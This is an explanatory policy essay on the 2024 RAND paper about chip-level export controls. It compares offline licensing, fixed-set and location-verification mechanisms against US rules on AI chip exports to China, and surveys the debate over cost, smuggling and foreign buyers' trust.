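# Policy trade-offs of chip-level export controls in the 2024 RAND paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues

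## The Commerce Department's question and RAND's paper

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips out of China. The controls cover the sale, and once a chip has arrived, nothing in it stops its holder from reselling it or using it for any purpose. Some researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are security features in a chip or its related hardware that enforce or verify rules about the chip's use. For instance, a chip might stop working without a current permit or be unable to link up with thousands of others.

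In January 2024 RAND, a US research institute that does much of its work for government, published an 81-page paper on chip-level export controls by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and five colleagues. Its subtitle repeats a question that the US Commerce Department had put to the public three months earlier, about whether a chip could carry a built-in limit good enough for the department to stop controlling its export. Lifting controls on such chips would return lost customers to US chipmakers, but it would also make national security depend on a device in a building that US officials may never enter. The department has to decide whether to accept a built-in limit in place of an export ban or only in addition to one.

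### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods with military uses. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each item on BIS's list of controlled goods has a classification number that determines which destinations require an export licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued on 7 October 2022, added two entries to the Commerce Control List: 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers, assemblies and components that contain them. Anyone sending either to China now needed a licence, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them by default. BIS said it imposed the controls because China was using advanced computing to modernise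 its military, including by designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens.

The original 3A090 controlled a chip only if it met several conditions at once. One of them, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), was a total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Bandwidth matters because developers train large AI models on many chips that must constantly exchange results. But a chip with bandwidth just below that threshold was not controlled, however fast it computed. BIS later wrote that it had learned of uncontrolled chips that were nearly as useful for training as controlled ones.

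The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced bandwidth in the definition with two measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now falls under 3A090 if it fits any row below.

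| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density measure is meant to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a few large ones. A chip with a performance of 1,600, a third of the main threshold, has a density above 5.92 if it measures 270 square millimetres or less, which puts it in the stricter class, 3A090.a. A chip of the same performance belongs to 3A090.b if it measures between about 270 and 500 square millimetres, and to neither class if it is larger.

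For data-centre chips in 3A090.a, the presumption of denial still applies to exports to China and the other countries under US arms embargoes. For chips in 3A090.b, BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception. The exporter notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipping to one of these countries, and BIS then tells the exporter whether the exception applies. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall under 3A090 only if their total processing performance reaches 4,800.

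The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen more countries, mostly with a presumption of approval. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It wanted to impede diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country barred from having it. The requirement also applies to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country when they buy elsewhere. These changes give BIS more shipments to examine but no control over a chip after delivery.

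### Question 2

Section D of the 2023 rule lists seven questions for public comment. The second is headed "Developing technical solutions to exempt items otherwise classified under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090" (ECCN stands for export control classification number). BIS asked for technical means to keep controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, and "dual-use" means it has both military and civilian applications. The agency wrote that products with a satisfactory mechanism "could then be exempted from these ECCNs".

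An exemption goes further than the licence exception for weaker chips. An exporter who uses the exception is still selling a controlled product and, for China, must still notify BIS. An exempted product leaves the classification, so the classification's licence requirement no longer applies to it. An exemption would therefore rely on the mechanism for control that the export licence provides now.

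In BIS's example, a manufacturer would sell a product containing a set of up to 256 AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations), along with ordinary processors and network cards. The chips would communicate at high speed within the set, but traffic between the set and anything outside it could not exceed 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The buyer could then train small or medium-sized models on the set but could not usefully join it to hundreds of others. For scale, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware of a frontier developer at more than 100,000 accelerators.

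BIS was thus removing bandwidth from the definition of a controlled chip while raising the possibility, in the same document, that a bandwidth limit could exempt a chip from control. The 2022 limit applied to each chip, so a buyer could take chips with links just below 600 GB/s and connect as many as the budget allowed. The limit in the 2023 example applies to the whole group, so 256 chips together get 1 GB/s, one six-hundredth of the 2022 threshold for a single chip.

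The agency also asked for proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, with comments on how long they would take to bring to market, what they would cost, and whether anyone would buy the resulting products. It invited other hardware-based ideas with the same aim. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the field, calls export controls a "blunt instrument" that also blocks legitimate uses, and infers from the question that BIS presumably saw value in a more precise one. It also notes considerable disagreement over whether such hardware-based solutions are viable, because of doubts about confidentiality and circumvention.

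### The RAND paper

RAND released *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* on 18 January 2024 as a working paper, a format it uses to share early-stage research. The subtitle is the heading of question 2 with the abbreviation spelled out. Kulp and Gonzales wrote the paper with Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael J. D. Vermeer and Zev Winkelman.

Gonzales is a senior scientist at RAND and a professor of policy analysis at its graduate school. He trained as a theoretical physicist and has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His RAND profile, *Daniel Gonzales*, lists expertise in advanced communications, electronic warfare, cybersecurity and quantum technology, as well as work on the supply chain for AI chips and on hardware mechanisms for controlling and locating them.

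The paper's subtitle shows that it was written with question 2 in mind, but it is unclear whether RAND submitted it to BIS as a comment. The paper came out on 18 January 2024, one day after comments were due. BIS had extended the deadline from 18 December 2023 in a Federal Register notice, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. There is no record of a filing in that notice or on RAND's page for the paper.

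According to RAND's abstract, copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues introduce the concept of a "hardware-enabled governance mechanism" and explore which export policy objectives it could support. They also analyse the threats to such mechanisms, the attacks that might compromise them and the protections that could counter those attacks. This analysis corresponds closely to BIS's request for proposals that resist circumvention. The abstract does not mention timing, cost or demand, the other things BIS asked about.

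Ten days before RAND published its paper, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlined a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips, as a platform on which regulators could run different rules (CNAS, 2024). The field has grown since then, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. The RAND paper concentrates on two mechanisms, offline licensing and fixed set.

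### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, each licence lets a chip do a set amount of computation, and the owner needs a new one each time that amount is used up. These licences are separate from the export licence, which BIS grants once, to a seller, for a shipment. The licensing is called "offline" because the chip checks the licence itself, without a live connection to whoever issued it.

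Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, is a critic of the paper and describes its version of chip licensing in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*. The chipmaker or a third party, such as the US government, would issue a licence for a certain number of calculations. After performing them, the chip would need another licence to perform more. O'Gara and colleagues, in a later paper that Kulp co-led, describe the licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of work. When that amount is used up, the chip stops or slows down.

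For this to hold, the chip has to detect licences that are forged or have already been used. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal design in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and names three security features the design would require. Firmware verification prevents the owner from installing altered code. Rollback protection prevents the owner from returning to an older version that lacks the licence check. Secure memory keeps the record of used licences even when the power is off.

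Castro illustrates the purpose with an example. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells 10,000 of them to a technology company in India, which later resells them to a Chinese firm or rents their computing power to the Chinese military. Nvidia or the US government then withholds further licences, and the chips become useless once their current licences run out. However, the licensing system does not detect the resale, so the issuer has to learn of it some other way. Until it does, the new owner may go on receiving licences meant for the old one. The size of each licence also determines how much work a diverted chip can still do after the issuer decides to cut it off.

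### Fixed set

A fixed set is a mechanism that lets a chip communicate at full speed only with a pre-authorised group of chips. BIS's example of 256 accelerators and 1 GB/s is a fixed set, and the agency also outlined one way to build it. Each device in the set holds a private key, a secret number, in a tamperproof part of its silicon called a root of trust. It uses the key to produce a cryptographic signature, which the other devices check to confirm that it belongs to the set. A device that cannot produce a valid signature gets a slower connection or none.

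Permission doesn't need to be renewed, because it depends only on which chips belong together, and on BIS's outline the maker could settle that before the product ships. A missing permission also has milder consequences than under offline licensing, since the chip still computes at full speed and loses only its fast links to chips outside its set. But because permission depends only on the grouping, a set resold intact would work for the second owner exactly as it did for the first.

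The slow link works because different uses of AI need very different amounts of communication. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), who credit the RAND paper with an earlier discussion of the approach, give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. A finished model running on those chips sends out only text, which the slow connection can carry. Training one model across many such groups would require them to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model's internal numbers, and these are far too large for the slow connection.

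The intended customers differ as well. Castro describes fixed set as a way for US companies to export small computing clusters, or consumer devices that contain advanced chips, such as games consoles, while making it hard for a buyer to combine the chips into a supercomputer. He opposes both mechanisms but considers fixed set "a much narrower intervention and significantly less controversial", because it doesn't let anyone shut down a customer's machines after the sale.

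## Whether controls in the chip would replace an export ban or add to it

The RAND paper's subtitle refers to exempting chips from export controls, but Castro reports that the paper's two mechanisms are "meant to complement, and not replace, export controls". Unlike an exemption, a supplement keeps the ban and adds some control over the chips that BIS has allowed to be exported.

Whether a mechanism replaces the ban or adds to it matters most when the mechanism fails. If BIS exempts a product and a buyer in China defeats its limit, that buyer has the unrestricted chips that the ban would have blocked. If the mechanism only supplements the ban, BIS still has roughly the control it would have had without it. An exemption therefore needs a much more reliable mechanism. But chipmakers have little reason to build a supplementary mechanism unless BIS makes it a condition of sales they want.

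The purposes Castro gives for the two mechanisms are more informative than the paper's subtitle or abstract. Offline licensing is meant to make diverted chips useless, which adds to the ban. Fixed set is meant to make it possible to export small clusters and consoles, which is closer to an exemption. The subtitle doesn't show that Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues preferred an exemption, because they took its wording from BIS, and the abstract copied by Longterm Wiki fits either policy.

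Both descriptions can be right if "complement" refers to the controls as a whole. BIS could exempt small fixed sets of chips while still blocking sales of ordinary chips to the same buyers. It would have to keep blocking those sales, because a buyer who can get unrestricted chips has no reason to accept restricted ones. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher's response to the RAND and CNAS papers, argues that a mechanism gives "no protection at all" unless every chip covered by the controls has one, because an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs.

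Other proposals fall between the two policies. CNAS suggested on-chip controls as a supplementary precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. O'Gara and colleagues note that a location check could also lighten the burden on chip owners, who could use it to prove that their chips had not moved. The controls would stay in place.

BIS tried a version of this without special hardware. Its January 2025 "diffusion rule" capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), data-centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported extensively. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule that May. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar approach for the hardware, in which BIS would certify secure chips and exporters would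 report regularly on whether the chips still comply. BIS could then withdraw favourable treatment without rewriting the classification, so a mistake would be easier to correct than under a full exemption.

### How much a fixed set would slow training

An exemption for fixed sets would depend on how much the slow outside link hampers training. The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from the RAND paper.

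If a model has 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and each correction takes up two bytes, one full exchange of corrections is 140 GB. The exchange takes 140 seconds at 1 GB/s, the limit in BIS's example, and about a quarter of a second at 600 GB/s, the 2022 threshold for a single chip and a rough stand-in for the speed inside a set of chips.

In ordinary training, sets of chips exchange results after every step. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a step covering 4 million tokens takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A set of 256 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in under 7 seconds and then spend 140 seconds exchanging results with other sets, so its chips would be busy less than 5 percent of the time. Even if adding sets didn't lengthen the exchange, a buyer would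 need more than 22 sets to match the speed of one working alone.

However, this depends heavily on how often the sets must communicate. If a developer could get good results by exchanging corrections only once every 100 steps, each set would work for about 11 minutes between exchanges and its chips would be busy more than 80 percent of the time. The 1 GB/s limit would then be only a minor obstacle. A regulator who exempted products based on this limit would have to keep checking it against new training methods, and could not easily lower it in sets already sold.

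BIS could start with a lower limit. If each of the 256 chips produced 4,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, their combined text output would be about 4 megabytes a second, or 1/250 of the limit. Cutting the limit to a hundredth would still leave enough bandwidth for text, but it would slow other uses. Loading a new 140 GB model onto the set, for example, would take almost four hours instead of 140 seconds.

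The number of chips in the set is a second threshold. At full speed, 256 chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. In its diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set 10²⁶ training operations as the point at which it would control the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models. One set would take about 12 years to perform that many. But a fixed set does not restrict what its owner does with a finished model, or with any other program that fits on 256 chips. BIS introduced the controls partly because of weapons design and surveillance, and some of that work may fit on 256 chips. An exemption for fixed sets could therefore allow some of the uses the ban was meant to prevent, even if it did not let buyers train very large models.

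### How much work a licence leaves on a diverted chip

Suppose, again for illustration, that each offline licence allows 30 days of continuous work at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations per chip. If 10,000 chips were diverted, the number in Castro's example, and each had a full licence, together they could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations before the licences ran out. This is about a quarter of the diffusion rule's threshold, and real chips would do less because they don't run at full speed all the time.

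A regulator could also work backwards, by deciding how much computation it can tolerate and dividing by the largest number of chips it thinks one party could divert at once. For a tolerance of 10²⁶ operations, the result is:

| Chips diverted together | Allowance per chip | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²² operations | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 10²¹ operations | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ operations | just over 1 day |

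These allowances assume that the issuer refuses the first renewal after the diversion. If the issuer took six months to discover the diversion and kept renewing until then, 10,000 chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, however small each licence was. Shorter licences limit the damage after discovery, so they are worth the inconvenience to honest buyers only if the issuer discovers diversions reasonably quickly.

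### Evidence of smuggling

Smuggled chips have not been discovered quickly. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He placed the diversion far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

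His account of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how little a seller may be able to find out. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments to the company, and Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

This is an argument for adding chip-level controls to an export ban, since export approval doesn't settle where a chip ends up. It also exposes weaknesses in the proposed mechanisms. CNAS considered tamper-evident chips, which show permanent signs of interference, potentially good enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. That approach fails if a buyer won't open the boxes. Huang also said that computers often stay boxed for weeks or months before setup. An offline licence limits the amount of computation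 rather than the number of days, so a chip resold in its box would still have its full allowance.

Congress is worried about remote access to chips as well as smuggling. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cites reports of Chinese developers using advanced US chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These chips stay where they are supposed to be, so a location check would not detect this use. Offline licensing could cut off the data centre, but only if the licence issuer learned who the data centre's customers were. A fixed set would limit the size of the cluster for every customer, including legitimate ones.

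### The H200 rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked about exemptions in 2023, an exemption would have allowed chip sales to China that were otherwise barred. In January 2026, BIS opened a way to approve some of those sales without requiring any mechanism in the chip. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would review license applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case.

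Most of the conditions are commitments or paperwork requirements. Tang and Tran (2026) list them in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Applicants must certify that the exports will not materially delay US orders or divert manufacturing capacity from US customers. Shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments for use in the United States. Licensees must identify downstream users, restrict resale, disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

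For chips in this class, an exemption is now worth less to the seller, who can get a conditional licence where before it would almost certainly have been refused. An exemption would still be valuable for Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, which the new policy doesn't open to China. The case for using controls in the chip to supplement export rules has become stronger, because BIS has approved sales with conditions on what buyers do afterwards, and Tang and Tran consider those conditions hard to audit once the chips are in China.

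They report renewed interest in hardware mechanisms for this reason, especially location verification. Participants in their working group valued it as a way to decide which chips to investigate, even at a resolution of a few hundred miles, though they didn't regard it as a guarantee against diversion. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but at the time of the memo it appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. It therefore seems not to have worked on the H200s that BIS was newly willing to allow into China, which belong to the previous generation, Hopper.

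The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (November 2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War designates as Chinese military companies. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. If so, case-by-case review has not stopped companies from applying to sell through doubtful intermediaries.

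Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was describing "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

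China was also limiting the trade. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips had entered under Chinese import licences. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. BIS would learn very little from a mechanism that only confirmed those chips were outside China, since the approved user is a Chinese company wherever the chips are.

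### Whether limits on chips slow China

All of this assumes that restricting US chips holds China back, which Castro doubts. He calls the export controls "a dubious policy" because China already has a stock of chips and is quickly developing its own supply, and he sees on-chip measures as a further cost with no benefit to customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek still released a strong model at far lower cost than its US competitors. It attributes that success to better memory management and synthetic data (computer-generated training material).

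Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, took the opposite view at a House hearing in January 2026. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), he said that selling the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Tang and Tran support the same side with firmer evidence than this prediction. They cite an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Before the policy, the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy from Nvidia was the H20, which by one estimate is about a sixth as powerful as the H200.

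These figures suggest that Chinese developers were still short of computing power more than three years after the controls began. DeepSeek's success doesn't contradict this, because a company that uses its chips efficiently can do more with additional ones. The evidence that the controls delayed China is stronger than the evidence that they will hold it back for good. Tang and Tran think China may use the H200 temporarily, while its own production grows, and they cite reports that China has approved some imports only if the buyer also buys domestic chips.

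A delay is useful to a regulator, but it limits how long any mechanism will be useful. According to rebuilding.tech, some mechanisms may need years of research before anyone can implement them securely. Mechanisms that supplement the ban, on chips sold outside China, could still help BIS detect or punish diversion after the delay ends. An exemption works only if Chinese buyers accept a restricted US chip, and fewer will as unrestricted domestic alternatives become more capable.

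## Effects on US chipmakers and on foreign buyers' trust

The RAND paper's abstract does not cover privacy, buyers' confidence, or BIS's questions about cost and demand. Other writers have debated all of these, some in direct reply to the paper.

An on-chip mechanism could help chipmakers regain customers. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that offline licensing might let them sell to buyers whom export restrictions would otherwise exclude. Under rebuilding.tech's proposed certification scheme, some less trusted countries could import additional chips if those chips qualified. The commercial objection is that a mechanism makes a chip more expensive or less attractive to people who can already buy it.

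Both arguments can be right, because they concern different buyers. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips would gain from access to a restricted version, while an Indian company that can already buy the unrestricted version would gain nothing. A fixed set sold under an exemption would mainly affect the Chinese company. Offline licensing is meant to stop diversion, so it has to be in the chips the Indian company buys, since a smuggler could resell those. This makes offline licensing harder to sell to customers, although it adds more to an export ban than a fixed set does.

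### Engineering costs and lost customers

O'Gara and colleagues write that a mechanism will "inevitably add costs" through research, testing and any extra components. It also has to work within the strict cooling requirements of AI accelerators. Rohlf notes that a pure hardware design costs more per chip than firmware, and that building it into the processor uses space that could hold more computing cores. Firmware is much cheaper, and Petrie estimates that existing chips with the right security features could support offline licensing within a year. Without hardware changes, though, an owner could defeat the licensing by physically attacking the chip. Firmware alone is therefore a poor basis for an exemption, which needs a mechanism that rarely fails.

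The most specific cost estimates are for location verification, a check that a chip is where its export approval says it should be. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The first-year total would be at most $13.5 million, less than 3 percent of the $500 million or more that CSIS gives for designing a leading AI chip. The estimate leaves out staff for audits and incident response. Offline licensing would cost more if it required new hardware.

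An illustrative calculation suggests that customers' reactions matter more than these costs. Suppose a company sells a million chips a year at $30,000 each and makes $20,000 on each one. A mechanism that added $100 to the cost of each chip would cost the company $100 million a year. If the mechanism drove away 1 percent of buyers, the company would lose $200 million in profit. If it took up enough of the processor to cut performance, and therefore the price, by 1 percent, the company would lose $300 million. But a $100 mechanism that raised sales by 2 percent could increase the company's profit. CSIS likewise reports that chipmakers worry less about the technical cost than about how a mechanism would look in countries that want independence from Washington.

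### Castro's critique

In March 2024, two months after RAND published its paper, Castro criticized the paper and the CNAS report on hardware security modules. He wrote, without giving figures, that the proposals could impose "considerable costs" on US chipmakers, making their products less competitive and computing more expensive worldwide. He also argued that export controls already send foreign competitors revenue that US companies could have spent on research, and that on-chip controls would make this worse while adding nothing of value to customers.

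The lost revenue is partly an argument for an exemption, since a chipmaker could recover some of it by selling restricted chips to buyers it cannot otherwise serve, though Castro doesn't pursue this. His point about value to customers is strongest for buyers who already have access. Even they might benefit if, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, a location report spared them other compliance work.

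Castro's main objection was that users in the United States and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computing clusters on its own authority. He compared this with American fears about Chinese technology. US politicians were debating the Chinese-owned app TikTok and banning Chinese drones, and the Biden administration had warned that China might remotely disable cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. He argued that if US officials would be outraged by such a mechanism in foreign equipment, they should expect even close allies to resent one in American chips.

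The best reply to the fear of a shutdown comes from CNAS, which points out that some commercial hardware already needs an operating licence, much as software needs a product key. CNAS would use such licences mainly on specialised data-centre chips, so few consumers would encounter one. However, if a supplier refuses to renew a licence, a company can usually take the dispute to court under its contract, while a foreign government would have much less recourse against a decision by the US government.

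The comparison with Chinese equipment is harder to answer. US officials feared concealed access in that equipment, whereas chipmakers would announce a licensing mechanism before selling the chip. But Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, which cites the RAND paper, that other countries could not verify that the United States had no secret back doors, or that it was not making unmonitored chips for itself. Vipra also warns of "function creep", in which a government introduces a control for one purpose and later uses it for others.

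If a company expects to use its chips for five years and sees a 2 percent chance each year of permanently losing its licences, it would lose about 5 percent of the chips' working life on average. A rival chip that was 20 percent worse for the money would still be a bad bargain. A government might reason differently, because a refusal could stop every licensed chip in the country at once, probably during a dispute with Washington, and an average doesn't capture that harm.

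The shutdown fear and the comparison with Chinese equipment are weak objections to the fixed set mechanism, because nobody needs to act on the chip after the sale. Castro finds this mechanism far less controversial.

### What each mechanism reveals and permits

| Mechanism | What an outsider learns after the sale | What an outsider can do after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Which chips need renewals, and roughly how much they compute | Refuse the next licence, so that the chip stops or slows down |
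| Fixed set | Nothing, if the maker settles the grouping before shipment | Nothing, unless the maker keeps the power to change the grouping |
| Location verification | Approximate location and the chip's identity | Nothing to the chip itself, though officials can investigate or refuse later exports |

Under offline licensing, the issuer doesn't need to see a customer's data or models. But if each licence covers a known amount of computation, the issuer can tell from the timing of requests how heavily a customer uses its chips, which might be useful to a competitor. The issuer could also demand more information as a condition of renewal. Under the CNAS proposal, as Castro describes it, a third party could verify how much computation or which data a training run used, and operators who refused to report could lose their licences.

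A buyer could comply with every condition of the original sale and still lose the use of its chips because Washington had changed its policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours offline licensing as a way to pause AI development, lists new export rules among the grounds for refusing further computation, along with moving a chip to a prohibited country or having links to a barred party. Short licences limit smugglers, but they also leave honest buyers more exposed because a policy change could cut off their chips sooner.

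With a fixed set, the buyer knows at purchase how the chips will be restricted. The limit inconveniences honest customers who want to expand, because two sets of 256 chips can't be combined into a fast cluster of 512. It also complicates repairs, since a replacement for a broken chip must belong to the authorised group. A chipmaker could solve both problems by issuing new authorisations after the sale, but it could then also refuse to issue them. Fixed set keeps its advantage over offline licensing only if the chipmaker gives up some of its ability to change authorisations later.

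Location verification reveals more than a fixed set does, but it is weaker than either RAND mechanism because it doesn't restrict what the chip can do. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The method needs no kill switch or back door, and it gives only a rough location without exposing the data the chip is processing.

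### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China only weeks earlier. According to CSIS, Chinese regulators cited claims by US experts that someone could track the chips' location or disable them remotely. The agency also demanded documentation of the alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

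Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as MLex reported on 6 August in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber also rejected kill switches on principle, writing that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in US technology. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but let officials decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

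The comparison with the Clipper chip only partly fits offline licensing. Anyone who stole the key for signing licences could issue them to smugglers, and anyone who disabled the issuer could eventually stop honest customers' chips, which is the single point of failure that Reber warned about. But an offline licence only determines how much a chip may compute and doesn't give officials access to private messages, as the Clipper chip did. The comparison hardly fits a fixed set if nobody can alter the set after shipment.

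The dispute partly supports Castro's warning about trust. Talk in Washington of such mechanisms was enough to cause Nvidia trouble in China, although Nvidia said its chips contained none, and Transformer suggests that the proposed US tracking law fuelled the Chinese concerns. But the episode is weak evidence about foreign buyers in general, because the complaint came from a government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips and that later limited imports of the H200 as well. Buyers in Brazil or Malaysia have different reasons for choosing a supplier. The episode also shows that leaving mechanisms out doesn't protect a chipmaker from suspicion, since it is hard to prove that a chip has no hidden controls.

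### Would buyers turn to rivals?

Trade groups predicted a wider loss of customers. The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require tracking of exported AI chips. ITI (2025), a technology industry association, wrote to congressional leaders in September 2025 that the bill would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their own chips as "tracking-free". It said US allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that they might consider more private. The letter included no sales figures.

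CSIS expects European and Israeli suppliers to benefit as well, and compares the case to the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or withdrawn from F-35 purchases, partly because they worried about US control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic independence also influenced them, so the case doesn't show how much the software mattered by itself. Vipra points to similar behaviour in computing, where India, China and the European Union support RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, to depend less on licensed suppliers such as Arm and Intel. They did so before any government required a mechanism in AI chips, which suggests that a mechanism would strengthen a motive they already have.

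Buyers can act on that motive only if they have a good enough alternative. Transformer described Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, as still far behind its US competitors in quality and scale. While that gap remains, many buyers will keep buying chips with a mechanism they dislike. A chipmaker could mistake these reluctant purchases for acceptance and lose the customers when a better alternative appears.

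### From "potentially infeasible" to a requirement

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, published on 3 March 2026, Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He said that rushing to require costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. "Untested" was too strong for location checks in general, because developers had already demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. However, demonstrating the method is much easier than building a system that works in thousands of data centres.

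Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that the company's representatives told him something different in private. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review* in November. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

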